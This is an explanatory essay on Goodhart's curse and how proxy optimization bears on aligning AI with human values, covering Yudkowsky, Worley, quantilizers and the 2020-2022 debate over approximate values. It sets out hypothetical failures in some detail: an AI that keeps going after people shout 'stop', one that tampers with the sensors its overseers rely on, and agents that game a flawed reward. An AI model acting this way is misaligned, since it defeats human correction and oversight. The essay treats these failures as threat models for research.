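# Goodhart's curse and what it implies for aligning AI with human values

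## Yudkowsky's argument that optimization seeks out errors in a proxy for human values

Goodhart's curse is a selection effect in which an agent that searches hard for the option with the highest score on an imperfect measure tends to choose one that the measure overrates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), coined the term for a problem in AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that act on human values. Nobody can write those values down in full, so an AI has to work from a proxy, either a score that engineers define by hand or one that the system infers from human behaviour, feedback or other data (value learning). Here, V is a score over outcomes that represents what people actually want, and U is the proxy score that the agent optimizes instead. Yudkowsky argues that even a U very close to V may lead a powerful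 AI to outcomes that people would hate. Researchers have disagreed since 2017 about whether he is right.

Yudkowsky made the argument in *Goodhart's Curse*, an entry on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles. The entry is undated, but it was up by September 2017. On the 24th of that month, MIRI (2017) listed among its research updates *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a post by the MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant. The post credits the term to Yudkowsky and repeats the entry's definition word for word. Gordon Worley's paper *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) also dates the entry to 2017.

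### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

The name "Goodhart's curse" combines two older ideas. One comes from decision analysis. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006) showed that a decision maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased (right on average). This is because the highest estimate is more likely than the others to be too high. A version of this in auctions is called the winner's curse, where the winning bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

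The effect grows with the number of options. *Optimizer's curse*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, reproduces Smith and Winkler's illustration, in which three options are all worth exactly zero and the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is also 0.85. With thirty options it is about 2, according to a textbook passage by Russell and Norvig that Luke Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. Smith and Winkler (2007), in a correction to their paper, recomputed their simulations and confirmed that disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, since the best option then tends to have the highest estimate.

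The other idea is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The usual wording is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In *Goodhart's Law*, Parker, Parsons and Azevedo trace this wording to Marilyn Strathern in 1997. Yudkowsky's example is a rule that banks must hold capital reserves of 3%, under a precise definition. Accountants then rearrange balance sheets to produce the highest possible figure under that definition, and the figure becomes a poor measure of the bank's stability.

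*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant (2018), distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. Causal Goodhart arises when someone intervenes on the system and breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Adversarial Goodhart arises when other agents exploit the measure for their own ends. The argument about AI and human values rests mostly on the other two, regressional and extremal Goodhart.

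In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error, which is the optimizer's curse. In extremal Goodhart, the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds at extreme outcomes. Garrabrant's 2017 post gives a toy example. The proxy U is a whole number picked at random from 0 to 1000, and the goal V is the same number, except that V is 0 when U is 1000. U equals V in 1000 of the 1001 possible cases, but an agent that maximizes U picks the one exception.

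*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of agents, rates regressional Goodhart as the easiest kind to address ("just use Bayes!") and extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate. With extremal Goodhart, a system can behave well for a long time and then change sharply as it scales up, with little or no warning.

### Ten actions

Yudkowsky's worked example is regressional. An agent chooses among ten actions, using unbiased estimates of their value. Five actions are worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates for them have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and the estimates for them have a standard deviation of $100.

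Yudkowsky says only that the agent is likely to pick one of the five bad actions, but the probability can be estimated. The highest estimate among the five good actions is around $12, so the agent picks a good action only if all five estimates for the bad actions fall below that. Each does so with a probability of about 0.63, because $12 is only a third of a standard deviation above −$20. The probability that all five do is 0.63 to the fifth power, or about 0.1. The agent therefore picks a bad action about nine times in ten, and the average true value of its choice is 0.9 × (−$20) + 0.1 × $10 = −$17, although the average estimate for that choice is about $99.

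In the example, the agent is disappointed, because it expects $99 and gets −$17, and it also suffers a loss, because it could have had $10. The disappointment can occur without the loss. If the five noisy actions had also been worth $10, the agent would have been just as disappointed but would have lost nothing. The loss occurs because the actions with the noisiest estimates are also the bad ones. The optimizer's curse alone does not settle whether that is true for human values.

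Smith and Winkler proposed a remedy along with the problem. Before choosing, the agent should combine each estimate with a prior, which is a probability distribution over how good actions generally are. Suppose that on the agent's prior the value of an action averages $0 with a standard deviation of $20, and that all the distributions are normal. Bayes' rule then tells the agent to multiply each estimate by

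$$\frac{20^2}{20^2+\sigma^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the error in that estimate. For the good actions σ is $2, the factor is 0.99, and an estimate of $12 hardly moves. For the bad actions σ is $100, the factor is 0.04, and an estimate of $99 drops to about $4. The agent now picks a good action nearly every time.

Yudkowsky accepts that this works if the prior is right and the agent knows how noisy its estimates are. But he objects that a search over a very wide space will also find the flaws in the prior and in the error estimates. Readers of Muehlhauser's post had already asked where the prior would come from.

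For example, an agent might choose among a million actions whose true values are distributed as its prior says. Its estimates have an error of $2 for nearly all of them, but for a hundred the error is $100 and the agent believes it is $2. The best of the ordinary actions is worth about $97, while the highest of the hundred mislabelled estimates is about $255. The correction barely lowers that estimate because the agent thinks it is precise, so the agent chooses an action worth about $10 on average. An agent with the same flaw that chose among ten actions from this pool would have a mislabelled one among its options about once in a thousand decisions.

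Yudkowsky lists conditions that would make a large search safe. The agent could have a good prior and know the variance of its estimates. Otherwise, the estimates could be very precise, or their errors could be mostly shared, which would raise or lower the estimates for all options together. The best options could also be better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. He does not expect any of these conditions to hold by default when an agent estimates human values.

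### Why small errors become serious

Applied to AI, the argument runs as follows.

1. People have values V, and some method of value learning gives the AI a score U that approximates them. U may even be an unbiased estimate of V at any given point.
2. The AI chooses by U. A more capable AI searches more options, including strange ones that no one considered when checking U.
3. An option can have a high U because V is high there, or because U exceeds V there. A hard search for high U therefore favours places where U exceeds V, and especially those where the value learning worked poorly.
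4. Errors that a weak optimizer would almost never have come across now decide what the AI does.

In the second step, the AI can search without checking possibilities one by one. Yudkowsky points out that gradient ascent, which changes a candidate in small steps in whatever direction raises the score, also selects from an enormous space of possibilities. If the score has an upward error, the steps lead towards it.

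The argument does not assume that the AI wishes anyone harm. Yudkowsky compares the AI to a genie that seems to look for the loophole in every wish, though it has no interest in lowering V, the measure of human values. It looks for very high values of the proxy U, which is where U is unusually likely to diverge from V. He also compares optimization to the enormous pressures in a rocket, which break parts that would hold in a gentler machine. Optimization pressure is how strongly, and over how many options, an agent selects for a high score.

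These steps give good reason to expect that U will exceed V at the outcome the AI picks, but they do not show that V will be *low* there. That requires a further assumption, just as the ten-action example had to assume that its noisy actions were bad. Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) offers some support for this assumption. It argues that a future shaped by a goal system that does not inherit human values in detail would contain almost nothing of worth. His best-known illustration is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one highly optimized experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might have every feeling that people enjoy but no concern for what the feelings are about, so it would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.

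"Value isn't just complicated, it's fragile," Yudkowsky wrote, though he immediately added that only some single omissions would destroy all value. If he is right, most outcomes far from the ones people know are poor by V, and a value-learning system also has the least data about them. The noisiest estimates would then tend to be of bad outcomes, as they are among the ten actions. But the essay argues for fragility by thought experiment, and Yudkowsky says in it that he is stating the conclusion and leaving most of the supporting argument to his earlier posts. Someone can accept the whole statistical argument and still doubt that value is fragile.

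### An AI that treats its score as an estimate

An obvious reply is to build an AI that treats U as only an estimate and keeps correcting it as it learns about V. Yudkowsky agrees that this is the approach to try, but he worries that someone has to formally define what U is an estimate of, and that this definition can also be wrong.

He therefore adds a third quantity, T, the formal target that the programmers tell the AI to align with. They hope that T means V. U is the AI's current estimate of T. As the AI learns more, U converges to T, which permanently removes the errors where U was higher than T. Learning more doesn't fix the places where T is higher than V, because the AI has no reason to treat them as errors.

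Moral uncertainty is a more careful form of the same reply. A morally uncertain AI spreads its belief over many possible scores and avoids actions that might be terrible. The hope is that it will be unsure where U and V differ, and so hold back there. In Yudkowsky's terms, this requires the AI's uncertainty about T to track the difference between U and V. He expects a wide search to find places where it does not, either because the AI has misjudged its own uncertainty or because it is confident and correct about T in a region where T is far from V.

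Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story. Programmers tell an AI that human values are defined by a formula T applied to human brains. The young AI knows little about brains, so it is very unsure about T. Because brains produce behaviour, it treats human behaviour as evidence about T, and it takes notice when someone warns it that killing the housecat is bad. Later, a far more advanced AI scans a human brain in molecular detail and resolves all its uncertainty about T. As the programmers happened to write the formula, T is highest when humans get heroin, because that is what the brain "maximally" wants. People shout "stop!", but the AI carries on because it already knows all it needs to know about T, and the shouting is no longer relevant evidence.

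In this story, T was wrong from the start, and the AI's ignorance kept it from the heroin outcome until it learned more about the world. This is why Yudkowsky thinks moral uncertainty may work in a weak system and fail in a strong one. The story depends on T being wrong. If T matched V, an AI that had settled every question about T would be just what the programmers wanted. But the story weakens the hope that uncertainty can make up for a mistake in T.

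Programmers could try to make the uncertainty last by choosing a T that even a superintelligence could never pin down. Yudkowsky answers that if no evidence can settle T, then human behaviour is not much evidence about it either, and the AI would again ignore "stop!". Programmers could instead make the AI so cautious that it never underestimates a danger. He suspects that such an AI would never act at all, or would be so inconvenient that its programmers would switch off the caution in cases that looked safe. The search would then exploit any mistakes they had made about which cases are safe.

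### The conditions he left open

Yudkowsky wrote that the exact conditions for the curse "have not yet been written out in a convincing way", and he gave a counterexample that he credits to Garrabrant. Suppose two quantities are positively correlated and jointly normal, and an agent can see only one of them. If it picks the highest value of the one it sees, the other will be lower than the agent might naively expect, but probably still very high. Picking the maximum is still the best strategy available, so the curse here causes disappointment but no harm. Later proofs work out how far this result depends on the normal distribution.

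Garrabrant's own post shows that a small change in the assumptions undoes the favorable result. In this version, U and V are still correlated and normally distributed, but only points inside a large circle are physically possible. Sampling more points and taking the one with the highest U at first gives increasingly high V as well. With enough samples, though, the correlation no longer matters, because the circle's boundary determines which point has the highest U. That point is near the edge where U is as large as it can be, and V there is only average.

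Yudkowsky saw an asymmetry between U and V as another clue. An AI that maximized smiles (U) as a proxy for happiness (V) would do best by filling space with tiny molecular smiley faces, which contain no happiness. An AI that maximized true happiness among humans would produce more smiles than there would otherwise have been, though only a minute fraction of the possible number. The best outcome by V therefore scores fairly well on U, even though maximizing U produces nothing of value by V. He describes U as having many peaks, the highest of which is not the one that corresponds to V's peak, but he calls this description handwaving.

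In a comment on the Arbital entry, Sören Mind (2017) suggested a different condition, that the curse appears in AI when V depends on high-level features of the world and U is a neural network's estimate of those features. An optimizer can then manipulate the input until the network's estimates of those features are as high as possible. This is the problem of adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered to fool a network. It requires an input with very many dimensions, so it would not arise with just two correlated numbers. Mind also speculated, more optimistically, that an agent that optimized his friend's values instead of his own would probably go wrong far less badly, because he and his friend see the world through similar concepts and only weigh them differently. If so, much of the problem would be getting machines to learn concepts like ours.

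Yudkowsky pointed to two remedies that limit the AI's search without correcting the flaws in U. Mild optimization means pursuing a goal without searching for the highest possible score (quantilizers, which choose at random among the better options, are a formal version). He regarded it as the direct way to address the problem. If "mild" is defined imperfectly, the AI may find a loophole that allows a lot of optimization, but a version that works most of the time could still prevent some failures. Conservative strategies restrict the AI to outcomes or methods that resemble ones people have already approved. This keeps it away from the vast space of untried options, where errors are likely, provided that the programmers define "resemble" well enough that a strong search can't find a way around the restriction.

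## Worley's 2019 case against existing alignment proposals, and the replies

Yudkowsky described a danger and some conditions under which it would not arise. Gordon Worley, an AI safety researcher, went further in *Goodhart’s Curse and Limitations on AI Alignment*, a 2019 post on the forum LessWrong. He argued that the curse would cause most existing proposals for aligning AI to fail, and said he was continually surprised that people still worked on them. Readers objected at length, and his replies show more clearly than the post what his conclusion depends on.

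His argument has the following steps.

1. The proposals share a rough plan. People build an AI, check whether it is aligned with human values so far, and adjust it where it falls short.
2. The check relies on something observable, such as human behaviour or a person's judgement of the AI.
3. What people or the AI observe is not exactly V. It is a proxy, U.
4. Choosing by U favours cases where U is higher than V, and more optimization pressure makes the gap larger.
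5. With enough optimization pressure, the AI therefore stops being aligned. People may not notice, because they are watching U.

The claim that people have only proxies to work with is hard to deny. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) similarly argues that developers can't in practice turn everything they intend into a formal objective, and that training errors would make a system deviate even from a perfect objective. Worley holds that any such gap becomes a failure under enough optimization pressure. The paper concludes more cautiously that, without a mathematical description of these gaps, nobody can distinguish them from the kind that become Goodhart failures under strong optimization.

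### Four proposals and three ways out

Worley applied the argument to four methods. In inverse reinforcement learning, an AI works out which goals would explain a person's behaviour and then pursues them. The cooperative form is a game that scores both the person and the AI by the person's goals, which only the person knows. With either method, the AI optimizes the values it has inferred, which may not be the values people have.

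In HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an idealized setup, a person answers questions with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and an AI learns to answer as the whole group would. In debate, two AIs argue against each other and a human judge picks the winner. In both, the proxy is human opinion, since people select an AI they believe does what they want.

Worley wrote that he expected all four proposals to fail. He added that HCH and methods like debate might escape the curse with careful design, though he wasn't sure anyone had done that work. His firm prediction therefore covers only the two forms of inverse reinforcement learning.

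He also doubted the obvious ways to avoid the curse. Developers could apply so little optimization pressure that the curse has no effect, but he did not see how such a system would do better than picking at random. They could try to optimize V directly, but he thought people only ever have observations, not V itself. Or they could find practical measures that shrink the problem until they can ignore it. The risks made him unenthusiastic about this option, though he allowed that it might be the best available.

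One commenter thought Worley was too dismissive of optimizing V directly. The commenter believed developers could make an AI's picture of the world accurate enough that its errors wouldn't cause misalignment. Developers would still have to match the measured goals to the true ones, which the commenter considered hard but not impossible in principle.

### Disappointment and bad choices

The longest exchange under Worley's post was about whether the optimizer's curse matters for alignment. One commenter argued that it affects only what an agent expects. If an AI expects a "super duper Utopia" and delivers a mere utopia, it may still have chosen the best plan available.

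The commenter imagined an AI that can judge which of two options is better by U, but not how good either one is. It can't be disappointed, because it never forms an expectation. Yet it would buy the same stocks and give the same advice as an ordinary AI with the same U. The commenter would worry equally about giving either AI the wrong U, and so concluded that the danger had to come from Goodhart's law, not the optimizer's curse. Worley conceded that an AI without a measure can't technically suffer from Goodhart's curse. He strongly suspected that something similar happens when an AI only ranks options, but knew of no proof.

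A small model shows when each of them is right. Suppose the options' true values, V, are normally distributed with a mean of 0, and U is V plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0. Both V and the error have a standard deviation of 10. Smith and Winkler's correction then halves each option's U to give its expected V. This leaves the order unchanged, so the option with the highest U also has the highest expected V, and no other way of choosing by U does better. With ten options, the winner's U averages about 22 and its V about 11, compared with an average V of 0 for a random choice. With a thousand options, the winner's averages are about 46 and 23. The larger search roughly doubles the disappointment, but it also roughly doubles the V that people get.

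The correction can change the order of the options if U is much less accurate for some than for others. Suppose the true values are spread as before, option A has a U of 12 and an error with a standard deviation of 2, and option B has a U of 20 and an error with a standard deviation of 20. A's expected V is then about 11.5 and B's is only 4, but an AI that ranks by U picks B, whether or not it expects anything from B. Worley's suspicion is right in this case. The correction would change the AI's choice as well as its expectations.

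B is still better than a random option. A search does worse than chance in a model like this only if the options with unreliable scores also tend to be bad, as they were among Yudkowsky's ten actions. Another commenter on Worley's post argued that when options differ in value, people who optimize will be disappointed but will still do better on average than people who don't. The commenter was unsure exactly which assumptions about the errors this requires, but one is that the largest errors are not concentrated on the worst options.

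Worley's main answer was that errors compound, since each choice depends on earlier ones and can fall short in several ways at once. He argued that the best outcomes still achievable get worse over time, and that people could end up worse off than if the AI had never started, although the decline might also reach a limit.

In the model, errors do not compound into a disaster when choices are independent. A hundred choices among ten options each would fall short of expectations by about 1,090 in total, but they would produce about 1,090 more V than a hundred random choices. The errors could compound into a disaster only if early choices spoiled later options in a way that U does not measure, for instance by using up something people value that was left out of U. A commenter gave a reason to expect this by mentioning the economists' theory of the second best, which says that in a system with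 many connected parts, an apparent improvement to one part can leave the whole worse than before. But that failure comes from what U leaves out and does not require random error in U.

Worley blurs this difference by equating Goodhart's curse with regressional Goodhart. He wrote that Manheim and Garrabrant had simply renamed the curse, and that he concentrated on it because alignment schemes usually fail that way. Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital is broader, covering anything people would regard as an error in defining the AI's goal. Regressional Goodhart is also the mechanism that a good prior can correct. The severe failures Worley predicts fit other mechanisms better. It is extremal Goodhart when an AI pushes the world into unfamiliar states where U no longer tracks V, and adversarial Goodhart when a debater learns to win over the judge with bad arguments. Worley acknowledged that schemes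 could fail in these ways too, but he did not build his case on them.

### Whether there would be time to correct mistakes

Another commenter pointed out that Goodhart's curse applies to buying apples at the grocery store. A shopper who picks the best-looking apples will probably find them a little worse than they looked, but this does no serious harm. Showing that the curse applies to HCH is therefore not enough to show that HCH would be catastrophic. The commenter wanted Worley to consider how much room each design leaves for correcting mistakes, since some leave more than others.

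Worley replied that this depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept. But he expected a superintelligence to optimize so hard that any deviation from V would become a serious problem. He also expected a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it too quickly for people to notice a deviation, think about it and step in.

Much of Worley's case depends on AI improving quickly. He conceded at the start of the post that researchers who expect slow progress have a reason to carry on, because they would have many chances to notice an AI departing from human values and correct it. One commenter suggested that intelligence may have limits, and that the first superhuman AI could level off far short of unlimited optimization power. People would then need to contain the problem well but not solve it perfectly. Worley replied that he had nothing unique to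 add and deferred to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writings had convinced him that AI would improve itself past the point where people could control what happens. The post gives no argument for a fast takeoff, and a reader who doubts there will be one can accept what Worley says about proxies and still expect people to catch many failures.

Slow progress alone would not be enough, because people would also need some way to see V separately from U. Worley gave an example from his own life. At about 11 or 12 he became obsessed with efficiency, down to how he held his cereal spoon, so that he would have time to do more in life. After a couple of years he noticed that he had gained little and that things he once enjoyed felt like work. He could notice this because he knew what he had originally wanted. He thought that an AI or a state in his position might well have kept going.

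Other commenters proposed designs to contain the damage. One would give an AI several measures, each tied to something people want, and let it optimize only where it can improve some of them without making any others worse. A bad option would then have to pass every measure. If each of five measures wrongly passes one bad option in a hundred, and their errors are independent, one bad option in ten billion passes all five. A search through a trillion bad options would still find about a hundred of these, and many more if the measures tend to be wrong about the same options.

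The same commenter proposed giving AI systems narrow goals, such as only answering questions, or putting a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects. Another asked whether people could build an AI with no incentive to use harmful means, such as seizing resources, without first defining "harmful" precisely. Worley answered that recent conversations had made him more optimistic about that approach.

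### Quantilizers

One commenter also challenged Worley's claim that weak optimization may be no better than chance, arguing that someone helping a friend with a blog post "but not going all-out" doesn't act at random. Worley replied with a different objection, that mild optimization only weakens the bias behind the optimizer's curse. He did not expect it to help unless it put a finite bound on the deviation from V, however strong the optimization became.

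Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, had already proved a bound of roughly this kind in a paper for a 2016 workshop, for agents she called quantilizers. A quantilizer starts with a trusted set of actions and a probability for each one, such as the chance that a human would take it. It ranks the actions by U and picks at random from the highest-ranked ones that together hold a few percent of the probability. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

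A quantilizer that uses the top 1% of actions can do far better than chance. If U is normally distributed over the trusted set, these actions have an average U about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean. If U is half error, as in the model above, their average V is still about 1.9 standard deviations of V above its mean.

The bound on harm takes one line to derive. Let γ(a) be the probability of action a in the trusted set, Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it, and q the fraction it chooses from. Discarding the rest of the set makes the remaining actions 1/q times as likely, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, then

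$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

With q at 1%, a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted set. If a human causes a disaster once in ten million decisions, a quantilizer based on that human causes one at most once in a hundred thousand. A maximizer has no such limit, because it can choose a disastrous action that a human would almost never take.

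This holds no matter where U is wrong. *Explained Simply*, an introduction to quantilizers, says the important part of Taylor's work is the proof that no method does better when people know only that the trusted set's expected harm is limited. It also gives a simpler method that is almost as good, drawing N actions from the trusted set and taking the best. This makes no action more than N times as likely, so a hundred draws give the same bound of 100.

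Taylor's result answers Worley's claim about chance, but it only partly meets his demand for a bound. The bound is finite because the quantilizer limits how strongly it optimizes. If q is one in a billion, the quantilizer is close to a maximizer over the trusted set, and the bound rises to a billion times the set's expected harm. The bound also depends on how safe the trusted set is. If ordinary human actions led to disaster once in a hundred decisions, a 1% quantilizer could cause a disaster every time without exceeding the bound.

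MIRI noted that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and Worley's worry about repeated choices is stronger here. If an AI quantilizes separately on each of three days, a disaster that requires a particular sequence of three actions can become 100³, or a million, times as likely. The AI could instead choose among whole three-day plans, but people would then need a set of such plans that they trust. MIRI also considered whether a quantilizer might hand its task to a maximizer, and answered that it can avoid doing so if such a step is very unlikely under the trusted set.

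It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer. In a discussion on the newsletter of the research organization Forethought, a researcher who proposes making AIs risk-averse called training one an open problem. The nearest thing in common use is a penalty in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains language models on people's judgements of their answers. *Explained Simply* points out that this penalty discourages a model from moving far from its starting version. But the penalty acts on an average difference between the two models, so it does not cap how much more likely any single action can become, and Taylor's bound needs that cap.

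## The dispute of 2020 to 2022 over whether approximate values are good enough

A quantilizer limits the harm from a flawed U by restricting the search. A simpler solution would be a U close enough to V that an AI could optimize U freely. From 2020 to 2022, researchers disagreed about whether any approximation would be close enough for a powerful AI. The dispute began with a theorem about proxies that leave something out.

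### Things a proxy leaves out

The theorem comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), first presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. In their model, a person values several features of the world and always wants more of each, but the features compete for limited resources. The person gives an AI a U that includes only some of these features, and the AI keeps raising U for as long as it can. If this process settles down, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little without lowering U and use the freed resources to increase a feature that U includes. That would raise U, so the process would not have settled down.

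Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and V is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, to represent users' limited attention. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement in U. As the system optimizes, V rises at first, then levels off and falls. If no feature can go below zero, the highest possible V is 20, with each feature at 5. Maximizing the sum of ad revenue and engagement takes those two to about 7.1 each and the others to zero, so V is about 14, which is a loss only if V started higher than that.

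Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell saw that driving the omitted features to their minimum "may not even be suboptimal", so they proved a second theorem that gives two conditions under which V falls below any given level. First, for each level of V, the states that reach it within the resource limit must form a compact set (closed and bounded). Loosely, any sufficiently extreme state must be either impossible to reach or bad. Second, some omitted feature must be able to fall low enough.

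The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a 2026 paper, objected that this does not show that V actually falls. It shows only that V would fall if the minimum were low enough, and it might not be. In his example, people care about happiness, x, and beauty, y. V is x + y, U is x alone, and the possible states are those with

$$2^x+2^y\le 20,\qquad x\ge 0,\qquad y\ge 0$$

The best state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a V of 6.64. An AI that maximizes U ends with no beauty and with x at about 4.25, so V is also about 4.25. People who started at (3, 3), where V was 6, lose by this, while people who started at (2, 2), where V was 4, gain slightly. The second group gains because beauty can't go below zero. If it could fall to −10, V would end at about −5.7.

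Even the people who started at (2, 2) would do better to stop the AI early. If it raises x without changing y for as long as it can, it reaches (4, 2), where V is 6. From there it can increase happiness only by giving up beauty, at a rate of 4 units of beauty per unit of happiness at first and 19 by the end.

Neth also objects that the compactness condition rules out any V with a limit on how bad things can get, although proxies can surely fail in that case too. He proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's. Under this condition, optimizing U for long enough leaves people worse off than if they had never started. The condition holds at (3, 3) but not at (2, 2).

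Actual Balance is similar to Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, but weaker. It requires only that nothing else could make up for losing one thing, not that the loss ruins everything. That is easy to believe if U leaves out something as important as health, but harder if it leaves out something minor. It is an assumption about what people value and can't be proved mathematically. The theorems cover only proxies that omit something, though a 2026 theorem deals with proxies that omit nothing.

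Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also suggested two remedies. The AI can keep every omitted feature where it was, so that any gain in U is also a gain in V. Or a person can keep replacing U with a new proxy that counts whatever matters most at the time. The second remedy works if the AI wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than the person can react. Neth replied that both remedies require people to keep track of features they left out because they could not measure them. He found it more realistic to stop the AI when things seem to be getting worse and then try a better proxy. But harm can take time to show, and the AI has to let people stop it.

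### How far an AI can pull valued things apart

The NeurIPS (2020) summary of the reviews of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper mentions a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, raised a more specific objection in 2022 after attending a talk by Hadfield-Menell. He accepted the theorem but rejected the assumption that an AI can vary each feature freely, subject only to limited resources. He argued that many things people value are correlated across the states of the world that are easy to reach. An AI also chooses actions, not states, and one action affects many features. This makes it hard to increase one valued thing without increasing another, and harder still to increase two or three others while leaving one behind.

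Marks concluded that for an AI of any given capability, there is an acceptable margin of error in U. If U is within this margin, the AI will do roughly what is best according to V, because it can't yet separate what U includes from what U omits.

Neth's example can illustrate this. Suppose the AI still maximizes x but can only reach states where x exceeds y by at most a certain amount. If that limit is 1, V is 6.47, close to the best possible 6.64. If it is 2, V is 6, and if it is 3, V is 5.3. With no limit, V is 4.25, as before. U is equally wrong in all four cases, but people who started at (3, 3) would gain from the weakest AI and lose from the two strongest.

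The margin therefore shrinks as AI becomes more capable. Marks did not think this settled the matter, because value learning may also improve, and U may get closer to V quickly enough to stay within the margin. He did not claim to know which would happen faster. The outcome would depend partly on whether people can judge an AI's finished work well enough to go on teaching it. He suggested that existing markets might offer some evidence. A market for air conditioners, for example, optimizes roughly for profit and good reviews. If it already sells people something very different from what they would want if fully informed, the margin may be narrow even for modest optimizers.

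One reader supported Marks by pointing out that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the features always compete, which guarantees a bad outcome in their model. This reader thought the assumption was false more often than not, and that the model was a good metaphor but could not predict how often proxies fail. Another reader was less reassured, because an AI can do damage without pushing omitted things to their minimum. It can set them to whatever level helps it, and it will probably aim for whichever high-U states are easiest to reach and keep. The same reader argued that value learning has fewer ways to win the race than to lose it, so optimists should have to explain why the good cases are likely. But the number of ways is weak evidence without some idea of how probable each one is, and developers would be working to make the good ones happen.

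### Small errors everywhere and large errors somewhere

In the same year, Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts questioned whether slightly wrong values would be a disaster in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). She pointed out that people's values differ somewhat, and that even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how their reflection went. She argued that human values therefore cover a range, and that a future controlled by an AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than one controlled by other people. In her view, those who expect disaster must show that developers can't get an AI's values close enough to human values, not just that they can't match them perfectly, and nobody knows how close is close enough.

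She also thought that Yudkowsky's examples of fragile value involve the wrong kind of error. He removes one value completely, such as boredom, and finds that the result is terrible. Grace compared this to saying that human faces are fragile because a face without a nose looks wrong. A person writing down human values might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. But systems that learn from a lot of data rarely make such mistakes. By 2022, image generators almost never produced a face without a nose.

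In Neth's example, omitting a value lowers V much more than moderately misjudging its weight. If U gives beauty nine-tenths of its proper weight, an AI that maximizes U produces a V of 6.640, when the best possible is 6.644. With half the proper weight, V is 6.47. V drops to 4.25 only if U gives beauty a nineteenth of its proper weight or less.

Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, accepted part of this. If U is never more than ε away from V in any state, the loss from optimizing U is small however hard the AI searches. To see this, let a be the state with the highest U and b the state with the highest V. Then

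$$V(a)\;\ge\;U(a)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;U(b)-\varepsilon\;\ge\;V(b)-2\varepsilon$$

so people lose at most 2ε. This rules out the simplest version of Goodhart's curse, in which any error at all becomes a catastrophe under enough optimization pressure.

However, U has to be accurate in *every* state. Jenner and Treutlein expected a U that was nearly right in the situations people understand and badly wrong in some others. In their main example, an AI tampers with the sensors people use to check on it, so that everything looks fine when it is not. If people train the AI by rating what they see, U will give this outcome a high score. More data of the same kind would not help, because people would rate the faked outcome as highly as the real one. This error is also unlike the differences between people that Grace described, since everyone would presumably object to the faked outcome if they knew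 about it.

They made a similar point about faces. An image generator imitates faces it has seen, but an AI meant to outperform people has no examples to imitate. The obvious method is to search for whatever scores highest with a model trained to judge results, but the image that scores highest with a face detector is not a face.

Grace had also written that she did not know how to describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes one, in which U gives a small reward for something that is useful only as a means, much as a person might value saving money for its own sake. An agent can wait at a stepping stone or go on to the real goal. Reaching the goal gives a large reward, M, but commits the agent to a very long time in an ordinary state. Suppose U also gives M/20 for every step the agent spends at the stepping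 stone. If each visit to the goal requires a thousand ordinary steps, going there gives an average of only about M/1000 per step, so the agent stays at the stepping stone forever.

This doesn't contradict the 2ε bound. The error is only a twentieth of M, but it is fifty times what the best plan earns per step, so the bound allows people to lose everything. Whether an error is small depends on what is at stake, which can be much less than the largest reward.

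Grace is right, then, that an imperfect U need not lead to disaster, and her comparison with faces gives a reason to expect AI to learn human values approximately. But we can't tell from the quality of ordinary generated faces what happens when something searches for the highest-rated image. How much this matters depends on whether future AIs will search that way.

### Turner and his brother

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued that approximate values can be good enough. In August 2022 he wrote an essay, mostly as an imaginary conversation with Yudkowsky, about whether the curse proves too much. Turner's brother cares about him but presumably doesn't have a perfect copy of his values. If optimization turns every imperfection into a disaster, then his brother, given superintelligence and complete power, would create a future that Turner would find worthless. Turner instead expected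 his brother to do a good job, and expected to do the same for him. So either his brother's care is already "perfect", or his brother would ruin his future after all, or the argument is wrong somewhere.

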